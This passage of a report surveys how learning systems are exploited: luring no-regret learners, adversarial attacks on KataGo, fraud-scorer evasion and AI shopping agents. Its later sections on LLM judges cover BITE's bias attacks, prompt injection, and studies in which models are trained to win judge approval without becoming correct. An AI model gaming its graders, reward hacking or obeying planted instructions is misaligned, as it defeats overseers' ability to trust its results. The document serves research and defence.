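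These are worst-case results for models with many parameters. An exam board that sets a single pass mark could find the stable mark with simple algebra if it knew how candidates respond. The more important limitation for security is that the basic theory assumes the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what happened earlier. This leaves out an attacker who first shapes what a system learns and then changes behaviour to profit from it.

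### Luring a no-regret learner

Advertisers often use software to bid in repeated auctions, and much of it behaves like a no-regret learner. Such an algorithm does nearly as well over time as the best fixed action would have done against the same sequence of events. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) cite an earlier study which found that most bidding on Microsoft's search engine Bing was consistent with this kind of learning, and they ask how a seller could exploit it.

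The attack works on "mean-based" learners, which almost always choose the action with the highest total reward so far. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which gradually raises the probability of actions that have produced high rewards.

Suppose a seller offers one item in each of 1,200 rounds. The buyer values it at 0.25 in half the rounds, at 0.5 in a quarter and at 1 in the other quarter, in random order. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 0.25 per round, or 300 in total. The seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1 for the other 600.

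For simplicity, assume that in every round the buyer's program calculates what buying would have earned at each of the three values and adds it to a running total for that value. The program buys whenever the total for its current value is positive.

| Buyer's value | Total after the free rounds | Change per paid round | When it stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0 | Never |
| 0.5 | 300 | −0.5 | At the very end |
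| 0.25 | 150 | −0.75 | After 200 paid rounds |

The buyer pays 1 in each of the first 200 paid rounds. In the last 400, it buys only when its value is 0.5 or 1, which is half the time, and pays another 200 in total. The seller earns 400, a third more than the best fixed price would bring in. The buyer overpays for so long because its past gains from free items outweigh its recent losses.

Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller who offers more options and times the change for each one can collect almost everything the item is worth to the buyer, or nearly 600 here. The seller doesn't need to know how the buyer's values vary. But this only works if the buyer is willing to bid above its own value, which never helps in common auction formats. A buyer program that rules out such bids is safer, although the seller could still earn 350 in this example by refusing low bids for the first third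 of the rounds.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended the idea from auctions to games in general. In the paper's example, an "optimizer" chooses between two rows and a learner chooses between three columns. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff followed by the learner's, and e is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
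| Up | 0, e | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer scores 2 when it plays Down and the learner plays Right, so it wants that outcome. If it commits to playing Down more than half of the time, the learner does best with Middle, and the optimizer loses 2 per round. If it plays Down half of the time or less, it can't average more than 0 in any column. The best fixed commitment, even one that mixes the rows at random, is therefore worth 0.

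The optimizer can do better by changing its behaviour partway through. Suppose e is 0.01, there are 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the column with the best record. The optimizer plays Up 500 times and then Down 500 times. This table shows what the learner would have earned from each column if it had played only that column.

| Point in the game | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
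| After 500 rounds of Up | 5 | −500 | 0 |
| After 5 rounds of Down | 0 | −495 | 0 |
| After 500 rounds of Down | −495 | 0 | 0 |

The learner plays Left during the first half, and the optimizer loses nothing. Once the optimizer switches, Left loses its small lead within five rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now be the better reply, but it would have lost so much in the first half that its total only catches up at the very end. The optimizer earns 2 in each of about 495 rounds, which averages 0.99 per round over the whole game. Real no-regret algorithms also make some random choices, so Deng and colleagues let e shrink as the game gets longer. The optimizer's average then approaches 1.

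The learner meets its own standard, because it finishes with a total of 0 and no single column would have given it more. The same sequence of moves works against any mean-based learner, and the optimizer can carry it out without seeing the learner's choices.

### What protects a learner

The learner in this example could have detected the problem by separately evaluating the rounds in which it played Right, where Middle would have earned it about 495 more. A "no-swap-regret" learner makes this comparison for every action it uses. Deng and colleagues proved that, over a long game, an optimizer can't gain significantly more against such a learner than it would from the best fixed commitment. The guarantee removes the extra gain from luring the learner, but the optimizer may still profit from that commitment.

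They also found that any no-regret learner has the same protection if it has only two actions or if the game is constant-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. Few of the systems in this report play constant-sum games. A shop and its sellers, for example, both benefit from a good sale.

In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) compared how learning algorithms perform against opponents with any possible goal. They proved that no algorithm does at least as well as a no-swap-regret one against all opponents and substantially better against some. In some games, another algorithm does beat multiplicative weights in this way. They also mention that in some contract problems, a learner that uses an algorithm the other side can manipulate leaves both sides better off. Their model covers two players who meet repeatedly,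 where the learner sees how the other has played.

An attacker might also be unable to work out the best exploit. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal plan against multiplicative weights in every game. The proof uses games in which planning against the learner amounts to solving a version of the travelling salesman problem, where the aim is to find the shortest route through a set of cities.

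This result gives weak protection in practice. It applies when the number of available actions grows with the length of the game, and efficient methods exist for some auctions and contracts, and for games with two actions per player. An attacker also doesn't need the best possible plan. Switching once from Up to Down takes no difficult calculation and beats any fixed commitment by a wide margin.

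*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) gives a more practical answer for auctions. The buyer in the earlier example learned separately for each value, so it kept overpaying at a value of 0.5 long after it had stopped buying at 0.25. In Zhao's method, each bidder learns a single strategy that covers all its values. The strategy divides the possible values into groups, from lowest to highest, and bids more for each higher group. It might bid 0 on the lowest 50% of values, 0.5 on the next 30% and 1 on the rest. The algorithm adjusts these percentages, which is why the method is said to work in "quantile space".

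Zhao proved that this makes any no-regret algorithm safe in the following sense:

seller's total revenue − revenue from a series of honest auctions ≤ bidders' total regret

An honest auction here is one where bidders do best by bidding their true values. The economist Roger Myerson worked out the most that such an auction can earn, so the first term can exceed Myerson's maximum by at most the regret. Regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, and so does the seller's extra profit per round. The result holds even if the seller changes the auction format every round.

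The guarantee assumes that each auction sells a single item, that a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning, and that a bid of zero costs nothing. It also assumes that each bidder's values come independently from a fixed distribution and that every bidder uses the method. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to a shop's ranker or a recommender, and a bidder who adopts the method alone can't rely on it.

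None of these guarantees covers a learning agent whose owner misinforms it. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) showed that an owner can exploit somebody else's agent this way. In one example, two firms let no-regret agents decide how much to produce. With the numbers scaled up, the market price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs either firm 50 to make. If both firms tell their agents the truth, each earns a profit of about 278.

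If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 37.5, the agent produces more and the other agent learns to cut back. The first firm's profit rises to about 313 and its rival's falls to 156. But the rival has the same incentive, and when both firms choose their best lies, each earns only 200. Both agents learn properly throughout, so an operator that inspected their algorithms would find nothing wrong.

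### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

Skill might also protect a system, since one that is good enough at its task might have few mistakes left to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it plays far better than any human and learned by playing against itself, so it had already faced an opponent trying to beat it.

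In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. They try to surround territory, and they capture enemy stones by enclosing them completely. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches through possible continuations. The more positions it searches before each move, the better it usually plays.

The researchers trained an attacking program to beat one fixed version of KataGo. It began with a randomly initialised network and played against earlier, weaker versions before moving on to stronger ones that searched more. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires being able to run a copy of KataGo, but not to see its weights.

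The first attack exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. The attacker secured one corner and left a few stones scattered elsewhere, where KataGo seemed to be well ahead. KataGo then passed too early. Under the scoring rules it was trained on, the scattered stones kept that territory from counting for KataGo, so it lost. This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

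The researchers fixed the weakness by preventing KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. They repeated the training process against the protected version, and this produced a completely different attack. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late.

The ring attack won all 1,048 test games against the protected KataGo without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against the original version searching 10 million positions per move, the attack won 72%, so more search helped but was far from a complete defence. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

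The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo without the skill that a win normally indicates, much as a keyword-stuffed page reaches the top of a search ranking without being useful. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned the strategy well enough to beat such programs without a computer's help.

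In theory, an idealized form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Actual training stops well short of that ideal, and a program playing itself may rarely reach the strange positions that the attacker creates. Go is also a constant-sum game, the type in which no-regret learners are hard to lure, but that result doesn't protect KataGo, which doesn't learn between games and so keeps making the same mistake.

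KataGo's developer later added positions from the attacks to its training data, a defence known as adversarial training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes attacks on the updated versions. Researchers trained an earlier ring attacker further, and it won 65% of games against the December 2023 version with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. They also found a different attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones. In February 2024 the developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. Another round of training produced an attacker that won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move.

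These win rates are lower than those against versions without adversarial training, and the latest attacker had to use a larger, more stretched-out ring. The defence probably made successful attacks harder to find, although KataGo still lost more than half of the games to an opponent designed to exploit it. Because the rules of Go determine who won each game, the developer could also use a program to generate and label new examples of failure automatically. Few operators of deployed optimizers can do this. The operator of a search engine, for example, has no such rule to determine which highly ranked pages are useless.

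## Fraud scoring and the arrival of AI shoppers

A bank or shop that scores payments for fraud usually learns which approvals were mistakes, because cardholders dispute payments they did not make. But a cardholder may not notice a fraudulent payment until the next statement, so the bank or shop can learn of its mistake weeks later, while the fraudster knows within seconds whether the payment went through.

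### How a fraud scorer works

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of feature that a fraud scorer uses. Raw features, such as the amount, the card brand and the merchant's country, describe the payment itself. Aggregated features, such as the cardholder's usual spending, summarise the history of the card or the payment terminal. A model trained on past payments uses these features to estimate the probability of fraud. Operators combine the model with hand-written rules, and investigators look at only the few most suspicious cases.

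The operator also has to decide what to do at each probability. Suppose a shop loses $200 when it ships a fraudulent order and loses $20 of profit when it refuses an honest one. A review costs $3 in staff time, and for simplicity the reviewers are always right. If an order is fraudulent with probability p, the expected costs are:

- Approve: 200 × p
- Review: 3
- Refuse: 20 × (1 − p)

Reviewing an order costs less than approving it when the probability of fraud is above 1.5%, and less than refusing it when the probability is below 85%. The shop should therefore approve orders below 1.5%, refuse those above 85% and review the rest.

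These thresholds only work if the probabilities are accurate. The model learns from payments that are at least several weeks old, so it can misjudge new kinds of fraud or customers. The labels are also incomplete. If the shop refuses an honest order without a review, no dispute follows, and the shop may never learn of its mistake.

### An attacker that learns from approvals

Earlier attacks on fraud scorers assumed that the fraudster had infected the victim's device and could read the card's past payments. Lunghi and colleagues studied a fraudster who has nothing but stolen or cloned cards and does not know their payment history. They divided each payment's features into those the attacker can choose, such as the amount; those the attacker can see but not change, such as the card number; and those the attacker can't see, such as the card's earlier payments.

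The attacking program fills in the features it controls and submits the payment. It receives a reward of 1 if the scorer approves the payment and 0 if not, and uses reinforcement learning to get as many approvals as possible in a fixed number of attempts. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's theory could send harmless test messages first, but here every test is also an attempted fraud, and the fraudster may lose the card if the payment is refused. The program therefore has to balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating those that have worked.

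The researchers used three sources of data: a simulator of customers and payment terminals, about 250,000 real European card payments from September 2013, and artificial clusters of points. They tested two common types of model, a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A simple rule also rejected any payment with an extreme value.

They compared FRAUD-RLA with "mimicry" attacks, which generate payments that statistically resemble genuine ones. The mimicry attacks had a sample of genuine payments to copy, which FRAUD-RLA did not need. The table shows the share of attempts that each scorer approved in some of the tests.

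| Data and attacker's position | Scorer | FRAUD-RLA, first 300 attempts | FRAUD-RLA, first 4,000 attempts | Best mimicry attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, controls every feature | Random forest | 15% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated, controls every feature | Neural network | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, card and terminal history hidden | Random forest | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, card and terminal history hidden | Neural network | 80% | 97% | 33% |
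| Real, a quarter of features fixed and half hidden | Random forest | 46% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, a quarter of features fixed and half hidden | Neural network | 88% | 96% | 26% |

The two models caught 82% and 81% of ordinary simulated fraud. But in the tests with hidden history, which are the most realistic, the random forest stopped most of FRAUD-RLA's attempts, while the neural network approved nearly all of them. An operator who compared the models only on past fraud would have had no reason to prefer the random forest.

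When the attacker controlled every feature, mimicry usually did as well as FRAUD-RLA or better, and on one of the artificial datasets FRAUD-RLA's success rate against the random forest was 47 percentage points lower than mimicry's. FRAUD-RLA did better mostly when the attacker controlled few features, as real fraudsters usually do.

The experiment gave the attacker an immediate and truthful answer after every attempt, up to 4,000 times. An attacker facing an operator's scorer could lose many cards getting that many answers. If each refusal made one card unusable, the attacker in the first row of the table would lose 255 cards in its first 300 attempts and about 1,000 by the end. The scorer also stayed the same throughout the experiment, whereas operators retrain theirs.

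Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA is not an immediate threat to any live system. They note that real payment data includes categories as well as numbers, that operators may notice a rapid series of attempts, and that feedback can be slow when people review payments. Another reason for caution is that the reward counted an approved payment of any size as a success, so a program would have scored well by making payments too small to be worth stealing.

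The test data also contained equal numbers of honest and fraudulent payments, though fraud is much rarer in reality. This might have made the attack look harder than it would be in practice, since a scorer calibrated to a 50% fraud rate will refuse payments more readily. The researchers are now studying whether a scorer becomes more robust if it relies mainly on features that attackers cannot see or control.

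### How much traffic comes from AI agents

Shops have long treated signs of automation as a warning of fraud, because few honest customers sent a program to buy things for them. Some honest customers now shop through AI agents, so fraud scorers also face a change that involves no attack. Figures on automated traffic can give a misleading impression of how common this is.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than 20% of websites, found that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that bots had passed humans for the first time because agent traffic was growing so fast (Tom's Hardware, *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*).

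The company's earlier figures make the change look smaller. In 2025 humans made 43.5% of requests for HTML, the code of web pages, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*. Bots made the other 56.5%, so if the two counts are comparable, the automated share barely rose. Search Engine Journal reports that this share also rose and fell during 2025, and that people made more requests than non-AI bots on some days from September.

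The 57.5% includes every kind of bot, and much of it comes from software that only reads pages. Crawlers copy pages in bulk for search engines or for training AI models. The 2025 figures give some idea of their share:

- Googlebot, which collects pages for both Google's search engine and its AI training, made 4.5% of all HTML requests.
- Other AI bots made 4.2%. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) counts training crawlers, search crawlers and bots that fetch a page in response to a user's question in this group.
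- Bots unrelated to AI made 47.9%, a group that can include other search crawlers, monitoring tools and attackers.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that search crawlers made 40% of the requests from bots whose operators it had verified, and AI crawlers made 20%. Many bots are unverified, so these figures don't give the crawlers' share of the June total, but they suggest that AI agents acting for shoppers were a small part of it. Yet *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post on Cloudflare's blog by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, describes crossing the 50% mark as a milestone for "agent traffic".

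The number of requests is also a poor measure of how many people or agents are active. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, a company engineer points out that a single question to a research agent may set off about 20 searches. An agent can therefore generate far more traffic than the person using it would have, without buying anything.

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring AI shoppers. HUMAN, which protects websites from bots and fraud, analysed more than a quadrillion interactions on its customers' sites and apps in 2025. It separated crawlers and scrapers, which collect information, from agents that navigate pages, fill in forms and complete transactions.

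Traffic from these agents grew by 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level, but it started from almost nothing. In December 2025 it was only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, which is one part of automated traffic. Over the year, 77% of agent activity was on product and search pages and 2.3% was on checkout pages. If agents followed the same pattern in December, their visits to checkout pages made up about 0.04% of AI-driven traffic, and some of those visits would not have ended in a purchase.

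The company's chief executive told MediaPost, in *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, that about 2% of all the traffic the company observed was agentic. That figure is less precise than the report's own breakdown, which supports a much smaller share.

Both companies sell tools for managing bots, so they benefit when website owners worry about automated visitors. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), for example, announces tools for identifying agents, deciding which to admit and charging them for access. Neither company's figures show how many orders agents place, which is what matters for a shop's fraud scoring, and that number may still be very small. An analyst told Osmonbekov that agents can't fully take part in the online economy until companies solve the problems of payment and liability.

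### When automation stops being a warning sign

If agents do begin to place more orders, the evidence that a fraud scorer relies on will weaken. Suppose a shop receives 100,000 orders, of which 0.1%, or 100, are fraudulent. Programs place 90 of these. If h is the share of honest orders that agents place, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an automated order is fraudulent:

P(fraud | automated) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × h)

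The next table uses the $3 review cost and $200 loss per fraud from the earlier example. Reviewing every automated order always prevents the same 90 frauds, which would have caused $18,000 in losses.

| Honest orders placed by agents | Number of these orders | Chance that an automated order is fraudulent | Cost of reviewing every automated order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | $570 |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% | $3,267 |
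| 10% | 9,990 | 0.9% | $30,240 |
| 30% | 29,970 | 0.3% | $90,180 |

When agents place 1% of honest orders, reviewing all automated orders is clearly worthwhile. When they place 30%, review costs five times what it saves. Review stops being worthwhile at about 6%, where the chance that an automated order is fraudulent drops below the shop's 1.5% threshold for review. The growth in honest agent orders causes this shift without any change in the fraudsters' behavior or any attack on the scorer.

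Until the shop retrains the scorer, the old probabilities will lead it to review or refuse many honest customers' orders, and slow labels will make this problem last longer. After retraining, the scorer will give automation much less weight and miss some fraud that it used to catch.

Automation can still be useful in combination with other evidence. Suppose new delivery addresses are 20 times as common in fraudulent automated orders as in honest ones. If agents place 30% of honest orders, an automated order to a new address would have a 5.7% chance of being fraudulent, which is enough to justify a review. When agents placed only 1% of honest orders, the chance would have been 64%.

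The signal also remains more useful at a shop under heavy attack. If 10% of orders were fraudulent and agents placed 30% of honest ones, an automated order would still have a 25% chance of being fraudulent. HUMAN's data suggest that shops differ this much. In 2025, carding attempts, which test stolen cards with small payments, made up 0.37% of checkout traffic at the typical customer and 10.65% at a heavily targeted one.

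HUMAN also reports that the rates of benign and malicious automation differed by only half a percent across all the interactions it analysed. If the rates were equal, an automated visit would be as likely to be malicious as benign. This is similar to the first row of the table, where automation is still strong evidence of fraud, but a shop that blocked every bot would turn away as many good bots as bad ones.

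That finding covers all activity on a site, including a lot of scraping, so it can't replace the fraud rate for orders in the calculation. It also depends on what a company regards as malicious. Thales, another security company, classed 40% of all internet traffic in 2025 as bad bots and 13% as benign ones, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. By that count, about three-quarters of automated traffic was bad.

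Fraudsters can use the same agents as honest customers. HUMAN's researchers saw someone use an AI browser agent to try a series of payment cards. Over two sessions, the agent tried 11 times to add a card and six times to pay, then tried to spend loyalty points when the cards failed. An honest shopper's agent might look the same at first, but it would have little reason to try so many cards. A scorer could catch this case by counting the cards, whether a person or a program entered them.

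The name an agent gives is less reliable evidence. HUMAN found that many requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from elsewhere. Companies are developing identity schemes to prevent such impersonation, but a verified agent can still act for a dishonest customer.

### Sellers that cheat agents

AI agents that can spend money can also be victims of fraud. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested how well software detects 20 kinds of fraud and misuse involving AI agents that pay for online services. In six of them, the seller is who it claims to be, so checking its identity doesn't reveal the problem. The seller might charge more than its listed price, add an invented fee, or deliver a cheaper version of the service than the agent paid for.

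The researchers generated artificial payment records based on real data on 1,647 services and 1,068 payments. They adjusted their own detector, gordonguard, to flag no more than about 10% of legitimate sessions. In the main test it flagged 6.5% of them and did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds of fraud. Four of those eight involved a genuine seller.

Overcharging shows why detection is difficult. In the simulated data, dishonest sellers charged 15% to 70% above the quoted price, but 14.6% of honest purchases also cost at least 15% more than the quote. To avoid too many false alarms, the detector allowed increases of up to 45%, and it caught only 3% of the overcharging. Catching more would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate purchases.

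The detector caught every case in which a seller made an agent pay repeatedly for the same thing, but it also flagged nearly every accidental double payment. Flagging both helps recover money but doesn't identify dishonest sellers.

Srivastava and Paul also tested garak, a widely used security scanner from the chipmaker Nvidia, on four kinds of misuse that should be visible in an agent's written reasoning. These included following an instruction that an attacker had planted and planning to get around a spending limit. Garak scored zero on all four. It was working as designed, since it did detect a standard jailbreak (a prompt meant to make a model ignore its restrictions), but it does not check for payment fraud.

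A language model acting as a judge did better, catching an average of 26% of cases, but it also flagged 13.3% of legitimate reasoning. The paper's pattern-matching method caught 20% and flagged no legitimate reasoning in this test. These percentages are imprecise because the test material contained only 51 distinct texts.

The payments were so small that human review made little economic sense. The median payment was $0.007, and the researchers assumed that a review would cost $1, about 143 times as much, so reviewing a typical payment would waste money even if the payment were certainly fraudulent. In the main test, running the detector and its reviews cost $138 to protect $18 of payments. Even at ten cents per review, the total cost was 1.3 times the value of the payments.

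This problem is specific to tiny payments. With the same rates of detection and false alarms, the system would roughly break even at a median payment of $0.05, and at $5 it would cost 22% of the money it protected. The $0.007 figure comes from a narrow sample: only six agents made the real payments, and one of them made 81.6% of the total. For payments this small, Srivastava and Paul suggest that people review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than review each payment.

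Both researchers work at Gordon AI and were testing their own detector, so they have a commercial interest in showing that existing security tools miss payment fraud. But they also published their detector's failures and most of their code and data.

### Checking what an agent is allowed to buy

If automation no longer separates good orders from bad, a payment company could check whether an order fits the authority that the customer gave the agent. Ogunsusi, who works on fraud risk at American Express, tested this in a simulation in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026). He took about 1.3 million artificial card payments and added 1,422 simulated agents, each with an identity, a trust score, a spending limit and a permitted range of purchases.

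The system combined a fraud scorer with checks on these permissions, then approved, reviewed or rejected each payment. It detected every payment outside an agent's permitted range and every misuse of delegated spending authority. These results mainly show that the checks worked, because the simulation recorded what each agent was allowed to do and the system compared payments with that record.

Compromised agents were harder to detect. These were legitimate agents that an attacker had taken over or manipulated, so their credentials were valid. The system detected 72% of these attacks and approved 27% of the payments. It automatically approved 35% of all simulated fraudulent payments, but the ones it stopped or sent to review accounted for 83% of the money involved. It also rejected or sent to review about 1% of legitimate payments.

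Most of the scorer's improvement came from data on customers' past behaviour. Ogunsusi measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a scorer catches most fraud and raises few false alarms. Adding the behavioural data raised the F1 score from 52% to 67%, and adding information about the agents raised it only to 69%.

The weakness of this test is that the honest agents did not really shop. Ogunsusi attached them to existing payments, which a program had generated to resemble those of human customers. The scorer treated buying at night as one sign of fraud, but a real agent might buy at any hour because a price had dropped. Honest agents could thus weaken the behavioural features as well as the automation signal, and the simulation could not measure that effect. Ogunsusi also did not test the system against attackers who adapt to it, and says it still needs validation on real payments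 by agents.

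## AI judges of papers, résumés and answers since 2023

Disputed payments reveal many of a fraud scorer's mistakes, but a language model that marks answers, shortlists job applicants or reviews research papers often gets no such correction. A rejected applicant usually can't show that the decision was wrong, and years may pass before anyone discovers that an accepted paper is unsound.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) traces the name "LLM-as-a-judge" to a 2023 study in which strong models such as GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. That level of agreement made LLM judges a cheap substitute for human markers, but it is little evidence of how well they judge material written to get a high score from them.

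### How a language model scores

An LLM judge receives the material to be judged along with instructions, which may include marking criteria and examples. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) explains that the judge can score one item, compare two or rank a longer list. Software then extracts the score or choice from its reply. The judge's parameters don't change while it works, so like KataGo it can repeat the same mistake until someone changes its instructions or replaces the model.

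Researchers have found that these judges are biased towards longer answers and towards lists and other formatting. They also tend to give well-written wrong answers higher marks than plainer correct ones. The order of two answers can affect which one a judge chooses. Many models also favour their own text, a bias called self-preference.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), from researchers at Berkeley, describes an auditing agent that looked for flaws in the software of AI benchmarks and built exploits that produced high scores without solving the tasks. Most of the attacks below instead give a learned grader material that it misjudges.

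### Learning one judge's weaknesses

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, an attacker that works out which biases a particular judge has. BITE starts with a good answer and picks one of eight kinds of stylistic edit, such as a change of length or tone. A second language model makes the edit while trying to preserve the meaning. The judge scores the new version, and BITE records how much the score changed. It keeps a pool of the best versions for further editing and stops after 25 rounds.

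BITE has to balance using edits that have worked against trying ones it knows little about. It does this by choosing the edit with the highest value of:

predicted gain + α × uncertainty about the gain

The number α controls how much BITE experiments. Suppose α is 1 and the uncertainty is 1 divided by the square root of the number of trials. If lengthening the answer has added an average of 0.4 points over ten trials, its value is 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72. If adding headings gained 0.3 points in a single trial, its value is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so BITE tries headings next. The real program also uses the question and the current answer to predict the gain.

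BITE raised the scores given by five judges by an average of 1.35 to 2.01 points on a nine-point scale. Scores rose even on factual questions, where style should not matter. BITE also beat every prompt injection and jailbreak that the researchers tried, although with one judge, DeepSeek-R1, it led the best of them by only 0.05 points. The comparison with prompt injection favoured BITE because it had 25 attempts and each injection had one.

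A test on automated paper review helps show where the gains come from. The researchers compared BITE with one program that repeatedly rewrote the paper for clarity and another that used BITE's edits in random order.

| Judge | Original score | Repeated rewriting | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
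| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

Learning the judge's preferences raised scores by 0.04 to 0.32 points more than random edits did. For most judges, simple rewriting accounted for more than half of the total gain. Some of that may be luck, because if a judge's scores for the same text vary between readings, keeping the best of many attempts favours versions that happened to score well.

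All five judges gave higher scores to longer text and more italics, but their scoring of other features varied. Gemini and Qwen, for example, gave higher scores to answers with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave lower ones. Answers that BITE had tuned for one judge therefore often did not score well with another. A standard correction, which subtracts the estimated effect of features such as length and headings from the score, made almost no difference.

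### Comparing answers with a reference

A judge given the correct answer may rely less on style. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges on exam questions from two difficult benchmarks. Two of the four models also wrote the answers, first normally and then using three tactics: padding the answer, offering several possibilities when unsure, and giving the correct answer first but contradicting it later.

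These tactics usually lowered the average score. The main exception was the smallest judge, Gemma-2-2B, which also gave much higher marks than the other judges on one benchmark. Judges that could only mark answers correct or incorrect were harder to fool than those that could give partial credit. On the harder benchmark, offering several possibilities raised the score on at most 9% of questions without partial credit, but on 13% to 49% with it. Losses on other questions often cancelled these gains.

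The judges in Khatore and colleagues' study had reference answers, but they also faced weaker attackers, which used fixed tactics instead of adapting to the judge's scores. The results therefore don't show that a reference answer would have stopped BITE. Reference answers are also unavailable for many of the things people want to judge, including most papers and résumés.

### A judge that solves the problem first

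An AI judge with no reference solution may accept an answer because it looks right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied the effect of training a model on such verdicts. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and learned to produce more like those it had accepted. Zhou checked the answers against correct solutions that were withheld from both the model and the judge.

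After two rounds of training, the share of answers that the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%. The share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The gap between the two follows from a simple formula:

gap = (1 − a) × w − a × (1 − c)

Here a is the share of answers that are correct, w is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and c is the share of correct answers that it accepts. The gap can't exceed 1 − a, so the judge can overestimate a model that is right 20% of the time by at most 80 percentage points, and one that is right 90% of the time by at most 10. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer without showing its reasoning. When the model could reason step by step, it was right much more often and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points.

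Adding more judges gave limited protection. A panel of models from three companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers. BITE had poor results when it moved from one judge to another because judges differ in the formatting they reward. The trained model instead exploited plausible arithmetic mistakes, which can mislead any judge that doesn't do the calculation.

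Zhou's remedy makes the judge solve the problem and commit to an answer before it uses the candidate's, then accept the candidate's answer only if the two match. A judge that worked through the problem with the candidate's answer already in view accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, while one that committed first accepted 1.2%. If the judge works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here.

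That limit is only useful if the judge is good at the task. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested this with four small programming tasks. One model wrote programs in batches of eight, and an evaluator scored them using a few tests and an LLM judge's opinion. Each new batch started from the two highest-scoring programs. After 12 batches, Gozel counted the programs that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed a separate, hidden set of tests.

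| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge that solved the task first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping number ranges | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading written durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

In the first task, the faulty programs also merged ranges that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge found the responsible line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge solved the task first, this problem disappeared because its own program was correct. But in separate trials the same judge solved this task only once in three attempts, so the perfect result may be partly due to luck.

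In the second task, the judge's own program accepted some badly written durations that it should have rejected, so programs with the same fault matched it and scored well. In one of the two runs, the evaluator gave the final programs 0.99, but they passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests, the same number as the judge's program. A search that keeps the highest-scoring programs can copy the judge's mistake without detecting it.

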